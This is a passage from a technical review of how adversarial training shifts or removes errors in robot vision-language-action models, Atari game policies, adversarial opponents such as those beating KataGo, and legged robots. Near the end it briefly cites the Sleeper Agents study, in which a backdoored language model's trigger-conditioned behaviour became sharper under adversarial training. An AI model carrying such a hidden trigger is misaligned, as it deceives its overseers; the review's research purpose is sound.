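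The gap is clearer with attacks that the training did not include. Zhang and colleagues designed a patch that attracts the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weights different parts of the image when it chooses a movement. The retrained OpenVLA failed on 96.6% of tasks with this patch, and the original model failed on all of them, so retraining hardly reduced these errors. Zhang and colleagues then penalised the model for attending to different places than the original model does on clean images. This cut the failure rate with the patch to 28.6%, even though they optimised the patch against the new model. The failure rate without a patch barely changed, rising from 23.2% to 23.5%.

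Both 2026 papers by Zhang and colleagues also include tests on a physical arm. With the attention patch in view, the arm's average success rate over three tasks was 23.0% with the original model, 40.7% after the earlier retraining and 65.0% with the attention penalty. On four tasks with the older type of patch, retraining raised the success rate from 20.3% to 48.5%. Neither paper reports how often the retrained models succeeded on the physical arm without a patch, so the effect of retraining on normal performance outside the simulator is unknown.

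### Errors that move to other disturbances

Patches are only one kind of disturbance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested π0 on 17 kinds, from shaky motors to reworded instructions. Their method trains the model on the worst small change to the demonstrated movements and on inputs altered in whichever way currently does the most harm. They also tried training on the worst-case movements alone, and with input alterations chosen at random. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent.

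| Disturbance | π0 | Worst-case movements only | Random input alterations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Constant bias in movements | 23.0 | 44.9 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 40.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 64.1 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| Misleading instructions | 79.2 | 75.7 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
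| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Training on worst-case movements alone comes close to providing the fair comparison that the robot tests lacked. The resulting model matches π0 on nominal success and does slightly better on average, but it fails 8 to 11 points more often when the image is rotated, shifted or recoloured. Errors have moved from some disturbances to others. Training on random alterations, with no search for the worst case, also moved errors, with fewer failures on dead pixels and many more on misleading instructions. The shift may therefore come from training on any narrow set of disturbances, whether or not an adversary picks them. The full method covers a wider set and improves on π0 for all 17 disturbances, though its nominal success is half a point lower.

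The most specific error pattern comes from an attack with coloured light. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, another vision-language-action model, to withstand such lighting and found that a naive version of the training taught it to ignore colour. The model still did well when they removed all colour from its images, which means it was relying on shape. On real tasks where colour mattered, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time under ordinary lighting, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model.

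This is a conditional error with a known cause, and one can name in advance the region where it occurs. It resembles the result by Tsipras and colleagues in which a classifier gives up the features that an adversary can reverse. The loss was unavoidable in their model, but here it could be avoided. When Watanabe and colleagues changed the adversarial training to preserve colour information, the model succeeded on 95.0% of the colour-dependent tasks in ordinary light and 88.8% under attack.

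## Tests of game-playing policies on ordinary image changes

Robot policies trained on worst-case movements failed more often when the image was rotated, shifted or recoloured. Atari games allow a simpler test of whether robust training replaces some errors with others in this way, because the screen is the policy's only input and the game score measures its performance. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, concluded from such tests that standard training produces more robust policies than adversarial training.

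### Three training methods and six image changes

All the policies learn by Q-learning, and the standard ones use a common version called DDQN. SA-DDQN, which Zhang and colleagues based on their state-adversarial decision process, adds a penalty to the training loss. For a screen $s$ with top-ranked action $a^*$, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

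The penalty is high if some allowed change to the screen would let another action overtake $a^*$. It stops falling once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ under every allowed change. Each pixel can change by at most one level on the 256-level brightness scale. RADIAL, the third method, computes interval bounds on the action values and penalises overlap between the bounds of better and worse actions.

Korkmaz alters every frame in the same way, without using any knowledge of the policy. The brightness and contrast change replaces each pixel value $v$ by $\alpha v + \beta$. The other changes blur the image, rotate it by a few degrees, shift it by a pixel or two, tilt its perspective, or add the artefacts of image compression. The measure of damage is

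$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

An impact of 0 means no loss in score, and an impact of 1 means the lowest score the game allows, which in Pong means losing every point.

Standard policies are fragile under these changes. A slight tilt in perspective lowers the standard Pong policy's score by 99.6% of its range, while an attack tailored to the policy lowers it by 99.5%. The tilt is also much harder to see. It rates 0.014 on a scale that estimates how different two images look to a person, while the attack rates 0.613.

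### The brightness sweep and the fixed settings

The clearest evidence against adversarial training comes from varying the brightness. When the brightness parameter $\beta$ is between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy loses almost all of its score, while the standard policy loses almost nothing. Korkmaz also varied contrast, rotation and compression, and found the standard policies more robust over a wide range of settings.

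These brightness changes are about 3 to 20 times the training budget, so they do not break any guarantee. But they show that robustness within the budget need not extend to larger changes, even ones that a standard policy withstands.

Korkmaz also compared the three methods on two games at fixed settings. The table gives the impact of each change.

| Image change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, standard |
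|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

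Of the 36 values, 32 are above 0.95. The settings come from earlier tests in which Korkmaz wanted to show that small changes can ruin standard policies. If a change lowers the standard policy's score by 98% of its range, another policy can hardly do worse, so most of the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

All four values below 0.95 belong to adversarially trained policies. The largest difference is for blur on BankHeist, where SA-DDQN loses 0.3% and the standard policy loses 98.3%. RADIAL loses 98.5% there, so adversarial training does not always protect against blur. The standard policy's advantage may also not extend to large changes. In the brightness row, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 40$ on BankHeist, SA-DDQN loses slightly less than the standard policy.

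The sweeps support the claim that adversarial training can make a policy more sensitive to moderate changes of certain kinds, especially changes in brightness. But it clearly made policies less sensitive to blur, so the general claim that it makes them less robust is too broad.

### Why brightness might matter more after training

Korkmaz explains the loss of robustness in terms of spatial frequency. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe sharp edges and differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the zero frequency. Attacks on standard policies mostly add high frequencies, and Korkmaz argues that training against these attacks therefore leaves a policy more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

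Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, measured the frequencies of successful attacks on three games, RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The attack searched for the smallest change that made the policy switch to another action, with every pixel moving by less than one level. If $\mathcal{F}(u,v)$ is the Fourier transform of that change, its energy at frequency $f$ is

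$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2$$

For SA-DDQN, the energy lay at lower frequencies than for the standard policies. The attack still succeeded within the training budget, which is possible because the penalty discourages changes in the action but rules them out only in states where the computed bound is tight enough to prove that the action stays the same.

The 2023 paper also includes Fourier measurements of the altered images, but not of the policies' responses. The tailored attack adds energy at high frequencies, compression removes energy there, and brightness and perspective changes affect the low frequencies. The tests therefore cover frequencies that the attack mostly does not change, but these measurements cannot show which policy is more sensitive to changes at those frequencies.

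Adversarial training also protects against low-frequency changes, but only very small ones, because a budget of one level per pixel includes making the whole screen one level brighter. Korkmaz's description of the training as focused only on high frequencies is therefore not quite right.

An invented example shows how adversarial training can make a policy more robust to changes within its budget but more fragile to larger changes in brightness. Suppose the best action leads the next one by 5 points, and this lead is a weighted sum of 100 pixel values. In the standard policy, the weights alternate between 0.1 and −0.1. An adversary can reduce the lead by 10 points if it shifts each pixel by one level, so half a level is enough to change the action. But a uniform change in brightness has no effect, because the weights cancel.

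After adversarial training, every weight is 0.02. The adversary can remove only 2 points per level, so the policy withstands any change smaller than 2.5 levels. But the worst change is now a uniform shift in brightness, and a shift of 3.1 levels removes 6.2 points. The smallest harmful change has moved from the highest frequency to the lowest, as in the 2021 measurements, and only the robust policy fails when the brightness changes.

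The brightness sweep is better evidence than the 2021 measurements that adversarial training creates new sensitivity, because the standard policy withstands the brightness change that harms the adversarially trained one. In the 2021 measurements, the smallest harmful change moved to lower frequencies, but this would also have happened if training had only reduced sensitivity to high frequencies.

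### Fewer sensitive pixels

The 2021 study also mapped how sensitive each policy was to individual pixels. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the policy would lose, by its own estimates, if it acted on the altered screen. On Freeway, the standard policy's sensitive pixels lay where the player moves, while the adversarially trained policy's formed a regular grid. On RoadRunner, the standard policy's sensitive pixels lay in several rows, in a part of the screen the player cannot reach, while the adversarially trained policy's lay in a single column. On BankHeist, the two policies had similar patterns, and the standard policy's sensitive pixels lay on the fuel gauge. Korkmaz concluded that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others.

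Sensitivity was also concentrated in fewer pixels after adversarial training. Korkmaz measured this by dividing the sum of the absolute values in the map by their Euclidean norm. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is $\sqrt{k}$. On Pong the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, which corresponds to a drop from about 2,480 equally important pixels to about 4. On Freeway the corresponding pixel count fell from about 2,890 to 420.

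This may be an improvement, even though it looks like a move towards isolated errors. A pixel's value in the map is zero unless removing that pixel changes the policy's action. A map with few sensitive pixels may therefore mean that few single-pixel changes cause the policy to make errors.

### Weaknesses that survive training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) tested whether adversarially trained policies keep the weaknesses of standard ones. Korkmaz computed an attack on a standard policy in one randomly chosen frame, then added the same pattern to every frame seen by an adversarially trained policy (SA-DDQN). The table shows the percentage drop in score, with random noise as a control.

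| Game of the SA-DDQN policy | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3 | 39.7 | 54.6 |
| Pong | 1.9 | 100.0 | 65.9 |
| BankHeist | 6.1 | 75.8 | 24.1 |

The patterns in the last column for RoadRunner and Pong came from a standard policy for CrazyClimber. An attacker could therefore do this damage without access to the policy under attack or even its game. Korkmaz takes the result as evidence that policies trained by different methods on different games rely on the same fragile features.

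Adversarial training seems to have reduced these weaknesses without removing them. Patterns from other games lowered the performance of standard policies by 82% to 92% on RoadRunner and 95% to 97% on Pong, depending on the attack method. If the patterns are comparable, SA-DDQN's losses were still about 60% to 70% as large. The study limits the overall size of the pattern rather than the change to each pixel, so the patterns may also exceed the per-pixel change that SA-DDQN was trained to withstand.

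Tests on standard policies show that a fixed pattern can do so much harm because it repeatedly pushes the policy towards the same wrong action. On JamesBond, one pattern repeated in every frame reduced the score by 61.2%, but a new attack computed for each frame reduced it by only 9.8%. The fixed pattern favoured an action that does not jump far enough to clear the obstacles, while the separate attacks led to different wrong actions. On CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions were changed to the same action, and the player got stuck.

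In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looked for each policy's main direction of sensitivity. Korkmaz computed, in every visited state, the change to the screen that most quickly turns the policy away from its chosen action, then found the direction these changes most share. Korkmaz reports that robust training leads to "disjoint" unstable directions that oscillate much more over time. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a policy can gain a new main weakness and keep an old one.

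The main direction also varies between sets of episodes from the same policy. Two sets of unaltered frames from the standard policy scored 0.99 on Freeway but 0.49 on Pong, where 1 means that the direction found in one set fully captures the sensitivity in the other. A difference between two policies therefore means little unless it exceeds this variation.

### When the second-best action is the wrong one

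A Q-learning policy also ranks the actions it does not take. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested this ranking by forcing the policy to take its second-ranked action in randomly chosen states. Adversarially trained policies lost more of their score than standard ones.

In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) also repeated the test with the lowest-ranked action. The table gives the average loss as the share of forced states rises from 0 to 1.

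| Game | Adversarial, second-ranked | Adversarial, lowest-ranked | Standard, second-ranked | Standard, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

In the standard policies, the lowest-ranked action does more damage than the second-ranked one, as expected, though only slightly more on Freeway. In the adversarially trained policies, the second-ranked action does more damage on all three games. Compared with standard policies, RADIAL on RoadRunner and Li and colleagues' method based on the largest Bellman error also lost more from the second-ranked action and less from the lowest-ranked one.

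Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies assign random values to the actions they do not take. But random values would make the two losses about equal, so a consistent reversal suggests a systematic cause. That cause could be the SA-DDQN penalty, which lowers the value of whichever action comes closest to overtaking the top one, and that action will often be a good alternative.

The test is imperfect because it forces the policy to deviate from the best actions repeatedly, while $Q(s,a)$ allows for only one deviation. Wasting every move loses the game, even though wasting one may have little effect. The losses measured when only a small share of states is forced are therefore a better check of the ranking than the averages in the table.

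Korkmaz also proves, using a construction with two states and three actions, that the penalty can reverse a ranking of actions. *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* completes the proof. In an example with numbers chosen to fit the construction, the actions are worth 1, 0.11 and 0.10. Learned values of 1.06, 0.103 and 0.106 overrate the best action and put the other two in the wrong order. With a budget of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, these values lower the penalty by 0.11 and raise the ordinary loss by 0.002. For small distortions, the drop in the penalty is roughly proportional to the distortion and the rise in the ordinary loss to its square, so a small enough distortion lowers the total loss.

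The proof does not explain the size of the measured effect. In the example, the last two actions have such similar values that confusing them barely lowers the return. The proof also leaves out the floor of $-c$ in the SA-DDQN penalty, which removes the incentive to widen the gap once the best action leads by $c$. The experiments do match the prediction about overrating, since the adversarially trained policies gave their best actions higher values than the standard policies did while earning similar scores.

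A wrong ranking has no effect in undisturbed play, because the policy takes only the top action. It matters when something such as a safety filter or a faulty motor prevents that action and the policy has to take its second choice. An image change beyond the budget can also push the policy to another action, though not necessarily the second one. Adversarial training could therefore make wrong actions rarer within the budget but more harmful when they occur.

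The misranking also weakens the evidence from the pixel maps. The maps measure each loss using the policy's own values for the actions it did not choose, and those values seem unreliable after adversarial training.

### One author and a few games

All of these game experiments are by Korkmaz, who also wrote the 2024 overview in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that calls robust policies neither robust nor safe. The overview restates the earlier results, so it adds no independent support. The comparisons of adversarially trained with standard policies also cover few games. The fixed image changes use two games, and the frequency measurements, the transferred patterns and the table of forced actions use three each.

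The 2021 and 2022 studies average scores over ten episodes of play. Their error bars show how much the score varies between episodes, but not how much it would vary if the network were retrained. Retraining could matter a good deal, since two networks with the same score on normal screens may react differently to a brighter screen.

Two studies by other groups, one on driving in autumn and at night and the other on robot policies trained on worst-case movements, make it more plausible that gaining robustness to one disturbance can reduce robustness to another. Neither study measured the frequencies of successful attacks or the values of untaken actions, so they do not test the frequency explanation or the misranking of actions.

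## Training against an opponent: which weaknesses remain

In most of the experiments so far, the adversary altered the controller's readings or images. The adversary can also be a second neural network that shoves a robot, blocks its path or plays the other side of a game. Such an opponent changes which situations the controller encounters, so a weakness can go unnoticed because no earlier opponent exposed it.

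### Two policies trained in turn

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an added force on the robot's foot against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands well-chosen forces might therefore also work despite errors in the simulator.

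Their method trains two networks, both from random weights. At every step, both observe the state, the controller sends motor commands, and the adversary applies a force to certain parts of the body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. Training alternates between the two networks as in the linear game, with several rounds of updates per turn. A limit on the adversary's force replaces the perturbation budget. The alternation can be unstable here too, partly because the adversary may learn faster than the controller, as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes.

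The adversary's strategy also resembled the linear solution. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the adversary pushed a leaning pole further over.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task against an adversary, each from a different random start, and compared them with controllers trained without one. With no disturbance, the adversarially trained controllers had a higher average return on all four walking and swimming tasks. The best of them had a return of 5444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5093 for the best standard controller, and 5854 on Walker2d, compared with 5418. On Hopper and Swimmer, the best adversarially trained controller had a return about 1% lower than the best standard one.

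They then changed the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor without retraining the controllers. The adversarially trained controllers kept more of their return, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they did better at most combinations of mass and friction. The adversary had changed neither quantity, so the training reduced errors it did not target.

The adversary pushed Hopper and Walker2d at the feet, where friction also acts, so its pushes could imitate a change in friction quite well. A force on the foot cannot imitate a heavier torso, which makes the gain under changed mass better evidence of generalisation. But the standard controllers trained without disturbances, so random pushes might have helped as much as the learned adversary did. Later robot studies compare against domain randomisation, a stricter baseline that randomly varies conditions such as friction, sensor noise and pushes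 during training.

### Opponents that win by confusing the controller

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) tested controllers for simulated humanoids that another group had trained by self-play, in which each policy competes against earlier versions of its opponent. The contests were a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze these policies, which they call victims, and trained a new opponent against each one for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had trained.

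In the running game, the new blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It usually won without touching the runner, which fell over. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. In sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of contests against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, less than normal opponents did.

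Gleave and colleagues then tested a runner that could not see the blocker, and runners retrained against the adversary. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see the blocker | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

The runner that could not see the blocker was nearly immune to the adversary, so the adversary must have won by influencing what the runner observed. Seeing the blocker therefore helps a runner against a normal opponent but makes it more vulnerable to an adversarial one. The three-state example involved the same tradeoff, since a policy that ignored its readings was safe from false ones but earned less reward when they were accurate.

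Retraining the runner against the adversary alone also reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Retraining against both mostly prevented this, though the normal blocker still won ten percentage points more often than before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each retrained runner, and these adversaries won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner.

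The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the retrained runner, whereas the original runner had fallen without contact. Retraining therefore seems to have removed much of the runner's confusion, even though a new opponent's win rate did not decrease. The win rate counts both kinds of fall as the same failure. The evidence comes from one game and one original runner, so other victims might not change in the same way.

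### Three defences for a Go program

The humanoids were not especially skilled, but highly skilled players can have such weaknesses too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. In earlier work, an opponent had beaten KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, although amateur players could beat that opponent. The opponent exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring, which Tseng and colleagues call the cyclic weakness.

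Go should be a favourable case for robust training because the best possible play is safe against every opponent, whereas no classifier could be both accurate and robust in the classification task by Tsipras and colleagues. Human players also learn to handle rings of stones easily.

KataGo's developer had already added one defence by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-picked positions that contained the weakness. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues built the other two defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and retraining KataGo, which played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came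 from the convolutional network's focus on small areas of the board. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits | New opponent's wins | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | New |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Cyclic |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic |
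| Nine rounds, separate opponent | 512 | 81% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds, same separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

Every defence failed against some new opponent, but the amount of search made a large difference. The separate opponent trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original opponent's win rate against the undefended program showed no such drop. Adversarial training therefore gave partial protection, which could not be seen from a single win rate.

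The one new weakness led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. Adversarial training may not have created it. The older program might have had it too, because an opponent that can already win through the cyclic weakness is unlikely to find another.

All the other successful opponents in the table used variants of the cyclic weakness, with rings of different sizes and different stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

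Most of the cyclic opponents began training as copies of earlier cyclic opponents, so their number overstates how dominant this class is. Two opponents in the table started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. One found the new weakness. The other, trained against the nine-round program, still learned a cyclic strategy. This is the better evidence that the old weakness survived, because that opponent did not inherit the strategy.

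Each retrained program beat nearly all the earlier opponents, and each new opponent could usually beat the earlier programs too, so the nine rounds were not cycling. The difficulty was the number of variants. Suppose a program has 100 variants of a weakness, and each round of retraining removes the one the opponent used and four similar ones. After nine rounds, 45 are gone, but a new opponent needs only one of the remaining 55. Its win rate could therefore stay high until the last variant was removed, even though the program's average failure rate across all 100 variants would already have fallen by almost half.

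Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating varied attacks with less computing might eventually make it possible to cover the whole class. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never need to judge such rings correctly. The transformer's failure supports this, since it shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause.

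### Small disturbances that topple a four-legged robot

A game's rules define what an opponent can do, but for walking robots the designer has to decide which disturbances are realistic. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller had helped a team win DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in tunnels and caves.

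Shi and colleagues let their adversary change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees and, in simulation, push each foot with up to 15 newtons. The tilt limit was plausible, because the robot's tilt estimates had errors of almost 3 degrees even on flat indoor floors. They also restricted how fast each disturbance could change and penalised abrupt changes, because an unrestricted adversary tended to jump between extremes.

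Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall. When they instead rewarded it for lowering the controller's return, it failed to topple the robot. Most of the controller's reward depends on walking well, so such an adversary learns to make the robot follow commands badly. The adversary's reward therefore influences which errors it finds and which ones retraining can remove.

In both simulation and reality, the robot lost its balance on flat ground when it received false tilt readings and misleading speed commands together. It stayed up when the tilt error was limited to 2 degrees. In simulation, no single type of disturbance within the limits could make it fall, but any two types together could, so a test that varied one type at a time would have found no errors.

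Random tests can also miss failures that a learned adversary finds. Shi and colleagues applied four standard push tests to a simpler controller, and none caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same maximum force caused a fall every time. In a related test, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded.

Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The retraining hardly affected performance under normal conditions. Across four types of terrain, the error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second, and the average joint torque rose slightly on two and fell on the other two.

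This is a better outcome than in Go, perhaps because the adversary controls only a few numbers within narrow limits, while a Go opponent can steer the game into an enormous range of positions. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to find one strategy per run and is not guaranteed to find them all.

Another of their experiments shows that retraining against one kind of push may not protect against a similar one. They first trained the simpler controller with random pushes mainly from the front and back, and none from the side. An adversary then learned to topple the robot with pushes to the left. After retraining, the robot withstood those pushes better but was still vulnerable to pushes to the right, even though its left and right sides are near mirror images. A second adversary found that weakness, and a second round of retraining reduced it.

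A designer can build this particular transfer into training. If $M_s$ mirrors a state and $M_a$ mirrors an action, one can penalise

$$\big\|\pi(s)-M_a\,\pi(M_s s)\big\|^2$$

The controller then learns to respond to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action, so resistance to pushes on one side should carry over to the other. Two later studies of walking robots include this penalty, though neither repeats the test with pushes from one side.

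### Humanoid and two-legged robots

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their adversary alters the robot's readings, its map of the ground, and its motor commands. Training penalises the adversary for every time step at which it interferes, so it learns to act only when the robot is vulnerable, for example as it steps from flat ground onto stairs. They compared this controller with one trained by domain randomisation, using the same kinds and sizes of disturbance. The robot made 20 attempts with each controller on each of five real terrains.

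| Terrain | Failures after random disturbances | Failures after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 9 | 2 |
| Stairs | 11 | 3 |
| Gravel | 6 | 2 |
| Sand | 6 | 2 |
| Grass | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 36 | 10 |

Adversarial training reduced failures on every terrain by between two thirds and four fifths. Stairs accounted for 31% of failures before and 30% after, so the training seems to have removed errors without shifting them between terrains. Only ten failures remained, however, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed. Part of the gain may come from extra training rather than the opponent, because the adversarial phase started from a controller that had already learned to walk.

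How often the adversary interferes during training affects how well the controller performs without disturbances. In simulation, when the adversary disturbed every step, this performance fell below that of domain randomisation as the disturbances grew. It fell more slowly when the adversary chose when to interfere. Zhang and colleagues explain that a controller under constant attack learns to be cautious all the time. Shi and colleagues gave a similar reason for using the adversary only in a small share of cases. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead restrains the adversary by modelling it as imperfectly rational, for a four-legged robot that must avoid a moving obstacle.

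*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues, 2025) tested a disturbance that the adversary did not use in training. The adversary pushed the feet of a 70-centimetre robot and falsified its commands and its reading of which way is down. In the test, run in simulation, a constant force pushed the torso, and the researchers timed how long the robot stayed up, to a maximum of ten seconds. The average was 8.48 seconds for the controller trained without the adversary and 9.71 for the one trained with it. Both controllers had also trained with random pushes, so the adversary added something that those pushes had not, unless the gain came from the extra training rounds.

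The gain was much larger for a disturbance the adversary did use. Under the strongest random changes to the speed commands, the success rate rose from 12% to 73%.

Adversarial training reduced some errors in ordinary walking, but not all. In simulation, the controller trained without the adversary fell over when told to walk forward, and the adversarially trained one did not. Adversarial training also reduced the error in following commands by 14% to 30% for sideways walking and turning, but the error for backward walking rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Motor torque was 5% to 12% higher in the five tests that both controllers completed. This fits the linear result that training against forces makes a controller correct more strongly and use more effort. ANYmal's torque did not rise consistently after retraining, so the effect may depend on the mix of disturbances.

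On a real indoor course of about 100 metres, the adversarially trained controller finished in 3.1 minutes and the other in about 6. Maslennikov and colleagues also report 40 minutes of operation at public demonstrations without intervention, but only for the adversarially trained controller. None of these robot studies compares the errors that differently trained controllers make in regular use, so their evidence on physical robots comes from short, planned tests.

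### What the adversary is able to search

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that most adversarial training methods assume a well-chosen set of disturbances, so that a controller robust to the whole set will also do best in use. If the set includes unrealistically hard disturbances, the controller may become too cautious. If it leaves out realistic ones, training does not directly reduce the errors they cause.

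Errors outside the set may still fall, as they did when Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of the torso, or stay the same, as they did with pushes to ANYmal's right side. In a language model, training can even sharpen the boundary between the two regions. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) implanted a behaviour that was meant to appear only under a certain condition, and found that adversarial training made it follow that condition more closely.

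All these methods assume that fixing the failures an adversary finds will also fix those it does not find. Training removes errors where the adversary searches, but its effect elsewhere depends on whether the controller learns a general rule, such as how to judge any ring of stones in Go, or only the cases it was shown.
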